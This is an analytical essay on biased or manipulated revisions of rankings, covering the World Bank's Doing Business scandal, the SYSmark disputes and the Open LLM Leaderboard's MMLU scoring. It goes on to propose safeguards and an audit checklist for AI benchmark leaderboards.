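The World Bank's annual Doing Business report ranked countries by how easy it was to run a company there, and governments planned reforms around it. It too was a composite index, and by 2019 it combined 41 indicators for 190 countries, according to the bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020).

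In January 2018 the World Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told the Wall Street Journal that changes to the report's method had been unfair and misleading. Zumbrun and Talley (2018), in *How World Bank Unfairly Influenced its Own Competitiveness Rankings*, reported that he promised to recalculate at least four years of rankings. Romer apologised to Chile, whose ranking had dropped sharply under its left-leaning president, Michelle Bachelet, and suggested that Bank staff might have had political motives. Four days later he wrote that he had seen no sign of manipulated numbers. He resigned before the end of the month.

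Romer's blog post *Doing Business*, which has public code, recalculated Chile's rank using every variable available for all five editions from 2014 to 2018, a rule he had set in advance. Between 2013 and 2017, Chile fell five places on this fixed set of variables but 21 places in the published ranking, so changes of method seem to account for about 16 of the lost places.

*Why the World Bank Should Ditch the "Doing Business" Rankings*, by Sandefur and Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, made a similar comparison for 2006 to 2018, using a constant method and a constant sample of countries. Chile's official rank had fallen under Bachelet, risen under a conservative successor and fallen again when Bachelet returned, with almost no change in Chile's laws. Sandefur and Wadhwa still thought a plot unlikely, and noted that the official and recalculated rankings differed much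 less for most other countries. Their main complaint was that decisions to revise the method depended on the results it produced. They argued that if innocent choices had put Chile first in the world, the staff would surely have looked at the method again.

Augusto Lopez-Claros, who oversaw the index until 2017, accepted that new methods explained part of the fall. In *Lopez-Claros Replies to Charges of Gaming World Bank Rankings* (Mother Jones, 2018), he pointed out that Chile had made two reforms over four editions, while Mexico had made eight and Colombia six. He called the claim that the changes targeted Chile "wholly without merit". But Romer's fixed list already reflects other countries' reforms, at least on the older measures, so those reforms explain five places of Chile's fall better than they explain the other 16.

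*Wrong Criticisms of Doing Business* (Center for Global Development, 2018) also defended the changes. It argued that they followed an outside review in 2013, and that an index is not at fault when its ranks move because its method changed. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats an unequal effect as proof of wrongdoing, but it doesn't help a reader who thought Chile's fall in the rankings reflected a change in Chile.

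The most thorough check was an independent audit. In *On the Integrity of the "Ease of Doing Business" Indicators*, Morck and Shou (2018) traced the figures for Chile and 12 other economies from the original survey answers to the published scores in the 2015 to 2017 editions, and found nothing altered. They also used the previous year's scores, which the Bank published under both the old and new methods whenever it made a major change. The table shows how many points, out of 100, each edition's new methods added to the overall score.

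| Edition | Chile | Average country | Chile relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| 2016 | −1.0 | −1.1 | +0.1 |
| 2017 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

Seven of the 11 changes to individual indicators hurt Chile relative to the average country. Chance alone would produce at least seven about 27% of the time.

These figures may be consistent with Romer's, even though a relative loss of 0.4 points seems too small to lower a country by 16 places. A country's rank depends on the scores of the countries just above and below it, which may not follow the worldwide average. If the new methods helped Chile's closest rivals, Chile could lose many places even if its own score moved in line with the average. The table also shows the effect of each change only in the year the Bank made it, while Romer left the new measures out for the whole period. An auditor of an AI index should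 likewise compare a model with its nearest rivals as well as with the average model.

The auditors had less evidence about motive. They asked Bank staff about each change of method and always got a reasonable explanation, but it came after the change and from the organisation under suspicion. Their audit is strong evidence that nobody altered Chile's data in those editions, but weaker evidence that nobody chose the methods with Chile in mind.

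### The altered data for China and Saudi Arabia

In July 2018 the World Bank (2018) announced that the audit had proved the allegations "entirely unfounded and without merit". By then, an edition with altered data had been public for more than eight months. The audit covered editions only up to 2017, and the alterations began in the 2018 edition. They helped China, which was not among the 13 economies the auditors checked.

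Members of the Doing Business team reported the alterations to management in June 2020, and the World Bank (2020) published its reviews that December. *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* (BloombergQuint) listed the corrections. China should have fallen to 85th in the 2018 edition instead of staying at 78th. In the 2020 edition, Saudi Arabia should not have been the most improved economy, and Azerbaijan should have been among the ten most improved.

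The internal auditors interviewed 15 members of the team. Nine said they had been pressured to manipulate data, and eight of those said they had done it. The auditors also examined 112 late data changes across three editions. Nine of the changes lacked a properly documented reason, and they were the same nine that staff had reported. This suggests that checking a changelog for missing reasons can help find manipulated data, though the auditors already knew which changes staff had reported and may have judged their paperwork more strictly.

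The Bank then hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how the alterations had happened. For *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*, Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) reviewed 80,000 documents, interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees, and checked records of who had entered the Bank's buildings. In 2017 the Bank was trying to raise capital from its member countries, and Chinese officials had repeatedly complained about China's rank. On 16 October a manager approved the final report, which ranked China 85th. Over the next three days, officials considered several ways to raise that rank.

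| Proposal | Effect on China's rank | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Add Hong Kong's data to China's | Up to 70th | Dropped for political reasons |
| Add Macao's data as well | Unknown | Impossible, because the team had no data for Macao |
| Count only the better of Beijing and Shanghai | Up, but other countries would rise too | Dropped |
| Alter three of China's data points | Up to 78th | Published on 31 October |

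The first three proposals were changes of method. Morck and Shou mention in their audit 11 large countries for which the Bank surveyed two cities, so a rule that counted only the better city might have lifted other countries as well as China. A small group of managers then looked for data points they could plausibly defend changing with the least damage to the rest of the report. One was the credit China received for a law on secured transactions. Because the law was unique to China, changing that credit wouldn't affect any other country's score.

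Altering a country's data is therefore a more precise way to help it than changing the method. The equivalent on an AI leaderboard would be to change one model's recorded answers or marks. Saved answers would reveal such a change, but a changelog of methods wouldn't.

The investigators also found that Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who was by then in charge of it, had brought forward a change of method because it would lower Azerbaijan's score. He distrusted the country's reported reforms. In 2019 a team member proposed a new way to score the protection of minority investors, intended for a later edition, but Djankov put it into that year's edition only weeks before publication. He maintained that the change made the report more accurate, but conceded that he may have been wrong not to consult countries first. The Bank's managers later called the change technically sound and said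 the team had applied it consistently to all countries.

This late change is the part of the Doing Business affair closest to what critics suspected of Artificial Analysis in September 2026, when the company brought forward changes it had planned for version 5. It shows that a sound revision, applied equally to everyone, can still be improperly timed. No one could have discovered Djankov's reason from the scores alone. Checking a rule book wouldn't have helped either, because staff said the change broke Bank policy but none of them could produce a written version of that policy.

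### What the investigators could not prove

Even with this access, the investigators couldn't trace every order to the person who gave it. They found no proof that Jim Yong Kim, then the Bank's president, told anyone to make improper changes, but thought it likely that his aides had done what they believed he wanted. Some information may also have been lost, because the Bank wiped mobile devices when employees left or upgraded them.

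The report assigned a key role to Kristalina Georgieva, who had been the Bank's chief executive and was running the International Monetary Fund by the time it came out. In a statement, she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role (IMF, 2021). The IMF's board then held its own review, which it said "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role, and expressed full confidence in her (Kurtenbach, 2021).

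Sandefur later pointed out in the Center for Global Development's *The Data Manipulation Scandal* that the investigators never claimed to have found an explicit order from Georgieva to manipulate data, and argued that none was needed. By the investigators' account, officials singled out one country after the report was final, tried several methods and stopped once its rank improved.

The reason for the Saudi changes is less clear. In a draft of the 2020 edition, Jordan was the most improved economy and Saudi Arabia was second. Djankov told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice on reforms, and Djankov had predicted in a speech there that its results would improve. But he told the investigators that two senior officials had prompted the change, and the officials denied suggesting that Jordan should lose its place.

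None of this settles the argument about Chile. Romer wrote in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that events had shown he was right to worry about how easily the rankings could be manipulated, and they do support that worry. But WilmerHale investigated other countries and later editions, so its findings are not evidence that anyone targeted Bachelet. The Bank discontinued the index in September 2021.

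### SYSmark and the chip makers

SYSmark tests PCs by timing common office tasks. Its publisher, BAPCo, is a non-profit consortium of technology companies. eWeek's *Benchmarks Challenged* reported that Intel, but not its rival AMD, had helped found it. In 2002 AMD complained that the newest edition unfairly favoured Intel's Pentium 4. It listed 14 tests that BAPCo had removed, all of which favoured AMD's Athlon chips, and several new tasks that all favoured the Pentium 4. It also objected to how much of the Excel part was now sorting, which suited Intel's chip.

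Independent reviewers saw a change too. Völkel's *Athlon XP Meets P4* found that all of AMD's chips beat Intel's on the normal test in SYSmark 2001. Tom's Hardware's *The Die Has Been Cast* reported that the 2002 edition made AMD look worse and that the testers were trying to find out why. Völkel's *At The Last Second* later found that AMD's Athlon XP 2600+ only matched a much older class of Pentium 4, and attributed this to slow memory access and software not optimised for AMD.

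An unequal effect is therefore likely, although these articles cover different chips and so don't amount to a constant-method comparison.

The list of 14 tests is weaker evidence of bias than it first appears. If each removed test had been equally likely to favour either company, the chance of all 14 favouring AMD would have been about 1 in 16,000. But AMD led under the old edition, so most of the old tests may have favoured it. If nine in ten did, 14 tests removed at random would all favour AMD about 23% of the time. AMD could also have left out any removed tests that had favoured Intel, so an auditor would need the full list of removed tests.

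AMD then joined the consortium to correct the test, according to *Benchmark Program Rewritten to Favor Intel?*, a post by BrookHarty on the news site Slashdot. By October 2004, AMD was using SYSmark 2004 in its guide to its chips' performance (AMD, 2004), so it presumably found that edition acceptable.

The dispute returned in 2011. AnandTech's *AMD Resigns from BAPCo Over SYSmark 2012 Concerns* reported that AMD, Nvidia and VIA had left the consortium. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Won't Endorse SYSmark 2012 Benchmark* quoted Nigel Dessau, AMD's marketing chief, who complained of unrepresentative tasks that favoured "our competitor's designs". TechSpot's *AMD, VIA, Nvidia quit benchmark group due to Intel bias* explained AMD's main example, which was that the test measured only the central processor even though many programs could also use the graphics chip. AMD and Nvidia sold graphics chips, so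 they had a commercial interest in that argument, but it could still be right.

BAPCo, which still had Intel as a member, replied in a statement quoted in Tom's Hardware's *BAPCo Bites Back at AMD's Departure*. It said that it was a non-profit consortium of many leading companies, including Dell, Hewlett-Packard, Microsoft and Samsung, that it had based its tests on real applications for nearly 20 years, and that its development process was open. Several of those members had no obvious reason to help Intel against AMD. But a list of members doesn't show which tasks they considered or why they rejected some of them.

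Some criticism came from people outside the chip companies. In *AMD Rejects BAPCo's SYSmark 2012*, Williams (2011) reports having found the previous edition's methods "borderline useless" and having discussed its problems with Intel and AMD as early as 2008. This supports the complaint that SYSmark was a poor test, which is different from the complaint that BAPCo had rigged it.

AMD made the charge again in 2016 with a video of two laptops that it called similar. The figures in CDRinfo's *AMD Says Bapco's Sysmark Is Not Reliable For Benchmarking* (2016) put AMD's laptop 33% behind Intel's on SYSmark 2014 and about 7% behind on a rival test, PCMark 8. The choice of test clearly mattered, but AMD had chosen the laptops and both tests. In each round of the dispute, AMD based its case on which tasks the consortium used. It would have needed minutes, votes or emails to show why the consortium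 had chosen them.

### LLaMA's low score on the Open LLM Leaderboard

In 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, ran a leaderboard with four tests. One was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four choices per question. Users noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper, and lower than Falcon, a rival open model.

Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* traced the problem to the software. Three public programs ran MMLU with the same questions but marked the answers differently:

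- The original code, from the test's creators, compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D, and took the highest as its answer.
- HELM, from Stanford, required the model to produce the right letter itself. If it produced some other word, it got no mark.
- The leaderboard's code, from the research group EleutherAI, compared the probabilities of the complete answers, with the letter followed by the text.

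The wording of the questions also varied slightly. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the eight models that Hugging Face ran through all three programs.

| Model | Leaderboard's code | Original code | HELM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 65B | 48.8 | 63.6 | 63.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 52.7 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| LLaMA 30B | 45.7 | 58.4 | 58.3 |
| Falcon 7B | 35.0 | 25.4 | 27.8 |

Under the leaderboard's code, the larger LLaMA trailed the larger Falcon by 3.9 points. Under the original code it led by 7.8.

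Meanwhile, users in the discussion thread *Issue with LLAMA MMLU results* had pointed to another possible cause, a fault in how the leaderboard's code split text into tokens, the small units that a language model reads. The fault seemed to affect only LLaMA models. Hugging Face's table doesn't separate the effect of this fault from that of the difference in marking, so it is unclear how much of LLaMA's missing 15 points each one explains.

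One outside check was itself disputed. Analytics India Magazine reported that the researcher Yao Fu had tested LLaMA and Falcon and found LLaMA ahead. According to the thread, Fu's code gave LLaMA about 63%, close to the figure in Meta's paper, but gave Falcon only 49%. A member of the leaderboard's team objected that the code had the models write out answers, whereas the original compared probabilities. A recalculation can therefore rank the models as expected and still get the gap between them wrong.

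Hugging Face had to choose a method for scoring MMLU after seeing how each one ranked the models. It discussed using the version with the highest average score, but saw that this might help weaker models too much. It kept using EleutherAI's library, whose volunteers had just rewritten the MMLU code to match the original implementation. That left the details to people outside the company, although everyone involved could see that the change would put LLaMA ahead.

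Hugging Face also reran all the models, which corrected scores that nobody in the thread had complained about. Falcon 7B's 35% was misleading too, since the model scored about 25% with the original code, roughly what guessing would earn. Correcting only LLaMA would probably have left Falcon 7B's score nearly ten points too high.

This dispute ended within weeks because anyone could run the three programs and compare the results. The public code also helped with the question of motive, because outsiders could see from its record of changes which version had produced the leaderboard's scores and that it came from a separate organisation. But publishing the code for one leaderboard didn't make MMLU scores comparable everywhere. A year later, Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) still found developers reporting scores with non-standard prompts, and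 released all of its own prompts and the models' answers.

### Evidence of effect and evidence of motive

The size of a change in rank is a poor guide to the motive behind it. Changes of method apparently lowered Chile's rank by about 16 places, and no evidence has emerged that anyone intended this. Alterations to China's data raised its rank by seven places, and emails show senior officials looking for ways to raise it. A critic who had seen only the two recalculations would probably have investigated Chile's case instead of China's.

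The strongest evidence about China was the list of abandoned proposals. Within three days, officials tried several unrelated changes, asked each time how the change would affect China's rank, and stopped when it improved. It is much harder to find an innocent reason for this than for reconsidering a single Chinese law. The published report contained no trace of the abandoned proposals, so only internal records could have revealed the pattern.

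For the September revisions of the Artificial Analysis index, the most useful records would be dated drafts of the version 4.2 weights and the date when staff first saw GPT-6 Astra's results on the candidate tests. If the weights were final before staff saw those results, nobody could have chosen them to help Astra, though someone could still have timed their release to help it. Calculating the ranking under several sets of weights wouldn't by itself prove favouritism, since a careful publisher tests a new method before using it. Messages showing that staff chose a set based on Astra's position would be much stronger evidence.

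The absence of a whistleblower is weak evidence that nobody manipulated a ranking. Members of the Doing Business team knew about the China alterations in October 2017, but they feared retaliation and didn't report them to management until June 2020, after Djankov had left. Artificial Analysis released version 4.2 only three months ago.

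## Safeguards against biased revisions

The World Bank needed a law firm's investigation to learn why officials had raised China's score. A two-point gap on an AI leaderboard is unlikely to prompt one. A publisher that wants people to trust its revisions therefore has to decide more of them before it sees the scores, and publish enough information for outsiders to check the rest.

### Rules set before the scores

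Written criteria for retiring tests make it harder for a publisher to drop a test because a particular vendor does badly on it. Before the September revisions, a blogger who writes as datamager proposed criteria based on the tests then in the Artificial Analysis index. Under them, the publisher would replace any test likely to saturate within six months, keep at least three tests that are still too hard for the best models, and let no test account for more than 40% of the measurement. A test would count as saturated once top models would be likely to score above 90%.

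The blogger also forecast when each test would reach that point, so the forecasts can be compared with what the company later did.

| Test | Forecast date of saturation | What Artificial Analysis did |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Already saturated | Removed it in September |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | About October 2026 | Replaced it in September |
| AA-LCR | Early 2027 | Removed it in October |
| CritPt | Early 2027 | Switched to a harder subset in October |
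| τ³-Banking | After 2028 | Removed it in September |
| SciCode | After 2028 | Removed it in October |

The criteria support the first four changes but not the removal of τ³-Banking or SciCode, so those removals needed another justification. The effect of removing τ³-Banking on Astra's position is unknown. One blogger's forecasts are a weak standard, but the example shows how auditors can use published criteria to identify decisions that need explaining.

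Such criteria take little effort to write, but they also have to cover leaks, faulty questions and unrealistic tasks, and realism is hard to reduce to a threshold. Epoch AI aims for tests that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used, which leaves it a lot of discretion.

Fixed revision dates stop a publisher from timing a change to suit a score, but they also leave known problems in the index until the next date. The average wait would be about six weeks with quarterly dates and six months with yearly dates. Quarterly dates seem a fair compromise because new tests can saturate within months. Artificial Analysis made twelve revisions in 15 months, and a quarterly calendar would have allowed five.

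Freezing revisions around launches is less practical. If 30 major models launch a year on random dates, a one-week freeze after each launch leaves about 56% of days open for revisions, a two-week freeze 31%, and a 30-day freeze 8%. Launches come in bunches, so the true figures would be somewhat higher. Someone also has to decide which launches count as major, and that choice would protect well-known vendors more than obscure ones. Artificial Analysis tried an informal freeze during the summer's launches and ended it the day after Astra came out.

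A simpler approach would be to revise the leaderboard only on scheduled dates and give every new model a permanent score under the version in force on its launch day. If a scheduled revision followed a few days later, readers would see the model's scores under both versions.

The strongest rule is to approve the tests and weights before anyone sees how the competing models score. The publisher can use older models for the trial run it needs to check that a test works. The weights can be based on outside evidence, as in Artificial Analysis's indexes for particular professions, which weight each ability according to how often it comes up in that field's work. The frequencies come from a classification modelled on O*NET, a US database of occupations. The company still has discretion over which test represents which ability.

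A publisher can prove that it settled its plan before seeing the results by posting a hash of the plan before it runs the leading models. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and any edit to the file produces a different code. The publisher releases the file afterwards, so that anyone can confirm the plan didn't change. It has to commit to one hash per revision, because otherwise it could post ten and reveal only the plan it liked. This takes almost no effort, and it would have shown whether staff settled the version 4.2 weights before they saw Astra's results.

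### An exception for urgent errors

Some faults should be fixed without a three-month wait, and British financial rules offer a model for this. *Article 4 Material changes to the methodology*, in the Financial Conduct Authority's handbook, requires the publisher of a financial benchmark to state its standard time frame for consultations, when it may use a shorter one, and what procedure it will then follow.

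For an AI index, the exception could cover wrong answer keys, broken software and grader models that a vendor has withdrawn. The publisher would publicly explain the repair and apply it to every model. It would also have to check the whole test for the same fault, since checking only one vendor's failed answers can make a comparison worse. Artificial Analysis met part of this standard in version 5.0.1 by regrading every model on CritPt.

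New tests and new weights would not qualify. Under such a rule, Artificial Analysis could have corrected AA-LCR's answer keys on 4 September and given slow SciCode programs more time, but the rest of version 4.2 would have had to wait. Astra would almost certainly have stayed behind Fable 5.1. At the weights then in force, the 16 corrected keys could have narrowed the five-point gap by at most 1.9 points, and only if Astra gained all 16 marks while Fable lost them. To close the rest, Astra would have had to gain almost 40 percentage points on Fable in SciCode.

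### Old and new versions side by side

A publisher can also run the old version alongside the new one for a set period. Each model then gets two scores, so readers can still compare results from before and after the revision using the same method. IOSCO's *Principles for Financial Benchmarks* (2013), voluntary standards from the international organisation of securities regulators, suggests this for financial indexes whose users need time to switch.

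The main cost of keeping the old version going is computing. According to Artificial Analysis, a task in version 5.0 cost $0.96 on average with the cheapest of the ten leading models and $13.04 with the most expensive, Fable 5.1. But the company still runs the tests that carried half the weight of version 4.3.2, counting GDPval-AA, which it now reports outside the index. It would have to run five more tests on each new model, or only on the leading models and a sample from smaller vendors.

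When a leaderboard has two official rankings, vendors can quote whichever suits them. The publisher should therefore announce in advance which version is the main one and when it will retire the other.

The new version also needs scores for old models. Globaia's *The Acceleration*, a website that charts AI progress, switched from Artificial Analysis's index to Epoch AI's in November 2026. It switched because version 5 of Artificial Analysis's index had rescored only the newest models, so the chart could no longer go back to 2023.

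Publishing every component score, to at least one decimal place, takes even less work, because the publisher already has the scores. Publishing them also reveals no questions from private tests. In datamager's view, Artificial Analysis does this better than most because it runs the tests itself and publishes each result. But it no longer displays its old leaderboards, so datamager had to recover four earlier versions from the Internet Archive. A downloadable file for each version, with the date, weights and component scores, would make that unnecessary.

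Artificial Analysis (2026) used a good format for old articles when it launched an index of cyber defence skills on 25 September. It labelled the article as the original, with results as of launch, and linked to the live leaderboard. About two weeks earlier, it had rewritten its article on Astra without such a label. The company also posted a good example of a changelog entry on its home page on 30 July, reporting that a new way of calculating cost per task had raised the estimates slightly but hardly changed how models compared.

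### Putting all versions on one scale

Linking places scores from different test versions on one scale by means of models or tests they share. School examiners use the same idea to compare students who sat different papers. The usual method is item response theory, which treats a score as the result of the model's ability and the test's difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model's expected score on a test is a logistic function of α(C − D), where C is the model's ability, D is the test's difficulty, and α is the test's slope. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score changes on either side of that point.

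Suppose an easy test has a difficulty of 140, a hard test has a difficulty of 150, and both have a slope of 0.2. A model with an ability of 145 should score 73% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. If a publisher replaced the easy test with the hard one, the model's plain score would drop by 46 points, but its estimated ability would still be 145.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both tests have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes differ.

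| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Gain in ability needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 points | about 13 points |

The abilities, difficulties and slopes are unknown beforehand, so a computer estimates them together by looking for the values that best fit the observed scores. This works only if some models have scores on both the old and new tests.

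The scores alone don't determine the scale. Ho and colleagues explain that the predictions stay the same if you add the same amount to every ability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. This doesn't favour Anthropic or OpenAI, because it changes neither the order of the models nor the relative size of the gaps between them.

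The index now covers 264 models and 59 tests, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch AI runs 13 of the tests itself, takes scores for 32 from outside leaderboards, and relies on vendors' reports for the other 14. Epoch AI acknowledges that vendors may report only flattering results, but most of those 14 are old tests, such as MMLU and HellaSwag, that hardly separate today's leading models. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index.

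Linking takes some decisions away from the publisher. In Epoch AI's statistical model, a test's influence on a model's estimated ability is roughly proportional to α²p(1 − p), where p is the expected score, divided by the square of the test's noise. A test therefore has about a fifth as much influence when a model scores 95% as when it scores 50%. Saturated tests lose influence without anyone having to decide when to retire them.

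Nobody chooses the weights by hand either. If WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally noisy, ARC-AGI has about seven times the influence on a model that scores near 50% on both. But the weights reflect how well a test separates models along one general scale, and a buyer may care about other abilities. A test of an unusual skill will tend to get a shallow slope and little weight, which disadvantages a vendor strong in that skill. Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't capture everything a model can do, and chose a single scale for its simplicity.

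Artificial Analysis launched a linked index of its own, the Progress Index, on the same day as version 5.0. It estimates general ability from the company's own tests, so that models released years apart can be compared. The company's trends page uses the Progress Index for charts over time and the Intelligence Index for comparing current models. This removes the apparent drop in scores each time the tests get harder, but the main ranking still depends on weights that the company picks.

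### What linking can't fix

A publisher could still favour a vendor by adding tests that suit the vendor's models. A linked score is roughly an average of the abilities that the different tests imply, weighted by each test's influence. If ten tests imply an ability of 160 for a model and the publisher adds two that imply 166, the estimate rises to 161, assuming all twelve have equal influence.

Dropping tests can also change the gaps between models while leaving their order almost intact. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used linked scores to measure how fast AI gets cheaper at constant quality, and found that prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52%. In a check planned in advance, Zhu excluded the tests that showed signs of contamination. The new ranking of models had a correlation of 0.998 with the original, but the estimated price change moved by 0.49 log points a year,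 two thirds of the original estimate. Such shifts matter to anyone who uses the gaps, as the South Korean contest did when it converted index points directly into contest points.

Old scores can also change when the publisher refits the index with new data, partly because the scale has fixed points. Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If new results widened the estimated gap between them by 5%, both would keep those scores, but a model at 170 would fall to about 168, even if its own results and raw estimate stayed the same.

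Globaia warns readers that earlier scores can shift by a few points between refreshes. Such a shift is as large as Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1, which people cited in its favour in September. The changelog should therefore record a refit like any other revision, with each model's score before and after.

datamager's version freezes published scores and fits only new models and tests around them. This keeps history stable but also preserves any errors in old scores. Freezing suits contracts or contests that depend on a published number, but refitting old scores is better for research on long-term trends.

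Linked indexes also need rules for changing their own method. According to Barry in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model in 2026 because it produces better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models. That is a good reason regardless of who benefits. But Epoch AI also uses each model's highest score on each test across effort levels and providers, which slightly favors models tested in more settings.

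### Registers, graders and auditors

A conflict-of-interest register is a public, dated list of a publisher's dealings with the vendors it ranks, including payments, investments, early access and tests that a vendor helped to make. A register can't prevent influence, but it lets outsiders check whether a deal came just before a revision that helped the same vendor. Some clients would object to disclosure, so the publisher could report payments in broad bands.

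The cyber defence index shows why a list of partners isn't enough. Artificial Analysis launched it with an alliance of Nvidia, IBM, Vercel and Collinear AI, and disclosed all four partners. One of its three tests comes from Collinear AI and another from Vercel, while Nvidia and IBM develop language models. A register would also record whether any partner paid, saw scores early or influenced the weights.

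Mixed grader panels limit the advantage that a grader model may give to models from its own family. AA-Briefcase assigns each item on a task's checklist to one judge, which grades every model on that item. MLCR-AA, the company's test of reasoning over long medical records, has three judges vote on each answer. This costs about three times as much as using one judge, but makes a single judge's preference less likely to decide the result.

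When a test has a single grader, the publisher could have another vendor's model re-mark a sample of answers. Suppose it re-marks 1,000 answers from one vendor's models and the two graders disagree on 2% of them. The net difference in score would have a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points, so the check could barely detect a one-point advantage.

Private tests need an auditor who can see the questions, the answer keys and the models' saved answers. The auditor signs a confidentiality agreement and publishes only the conclusions. Such an audit could show whether a supposedly faulty question really was faulty, and whether anyone had altered a model's marks. It costs money and adds another way for questions to leak. An auditor paid by the publisher also has a reason to be lenient, so the contract should guarantee publication whatever the outcome.

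The auditor could also check whether a test measures what the publisher says it does. *BenchMIRT*, a method the Allen Institute for AI released in September 2026, analyses tests question by question to find which abilities they measure.

### What carries over from financial benchmarks

IOSCO wrote its principles after banks manipulated interest-rate benchmarks such as LIBOR, which helped determine payments on loans and other contracts. The banks supplied the data and could profit from the result. AI vendors are in a similar position when they supply models for testing and use the ranking in their marketing.

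The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2016/1011* (2016) turned similar ideas into law. Under *Article 13 Transparency of methodology*, a publisher must define what counts as a material change and explain how it will consult people about one. The version kept in British law, *Regulation (EU) 2016/1011* (2016), requires the publisher to give notice early enough for people to analyse the effect of the change, and afterwards to release their comments and its replies, except where a commenter asked for confidentiality.

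| Financial rule | Use for an AI index |
|---|---|
| Consult before a material change | Useful, but vendors will argue for tests that suit them, so their comments should be public |
| Keep the old benchmark running for a time | Carries over directly |
| Disclose conflicts and separate the benchmark from conflicting business | Disclosure carries over; separation is hard for a small company |
| Keep records for five years | Carries over, and would preserve drafts of tests and weights |
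| Encourage those who supply data to submit all of it | Would discourage vendors from testing many private versions and publishing the best |
| Base the benchmark on real transactions | Does not carry over, because ability has no market price |

Consultation is the hardest of these safeguards to adapt to AI leaderboards. Users of a financial benchmark may hold contracts that last for years, so they value stability. People choosing an AI model want an up-to-date ranking, and a long consultation would leave saturated tests in place. Two or three weeks would probably be enough. To consult on a private test, the publisher can describe it and release sample questions without revealing the rest.

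The EU regulation doesn't legally bind AI leaderboards either. It defines a benchmark as an index that determines payments under a financial instrument or contract, or that measures an investment fund's performance. It limits "financial contract" to certain credit agreements, which excludes a government contest for computing power. Since January 2026, most of its obligations have applied only to critical, significant and certain climate benchmarks. The European Commission had proposed narrowing the scope as part of a package to simplify reporting requirements, according to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2023)660* (2023). If lawmakers found the full rules too heavy for many financial indexes, those rules are unlikely to suit a young AI company.

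IOSCO's voluntary approach is a better fit. IOSCO asks publishers to report every year how far they comply, and it allows a small publisher to depart from a principle if it explains how it meets the same aim. The publisher of an AI index could adopt this approach immediately, and governments that use the index could make that a condition of their use.

### A checklist for auditing a revision

Of the findings below, drafts and saved answers could come close to settling a case, while most of the others only make one explanation more likely.

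| What to check | Points to improvement | Points to favouritism |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the change | A fault that anyone can confirm | No argument except that a vendor ranked too low |
| Same reason with the scores reversed | Still justifies the change | Works only for the vendor that gained |
| Date | Announced before the scores existed | Chosen after a vendor's disappointing score |
| Drafts of tests and weights | Final before staff saw the scores | Several attempts, ending when one vendor rose |
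| Search for errors | Covered all models, including surprisingly high scores | Covered only one vendor's failures |
| Old and new scores for the same models | Published for every vendor | Withheld, or published only for models that gained |
| Weights and scaling | Follow a rule set in advance | Unexplained changes that lift one vendor |
| Changelog | Complete and dated | Omissions that repeatedly hide gains for one vendor |
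| Grader models | Gaps hold when another vendor's model marks the answers | One vendor's gain disappears under another grader |
| Saved answers and marks | Match the published scores | Altered for one vendor's model |
| Dealings with vendors | Disclosed, and unrelated to who gained | A deal or request just before a change that helped that vendor |
| Later results on outside tests | The new version predicts them better than the old one | The new version predicts them worse, and overrates one vendor |
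| Series of revisions | Gains go to different vendors, or outside tests support them | A vendor named in advance keeps gaining without outside support |
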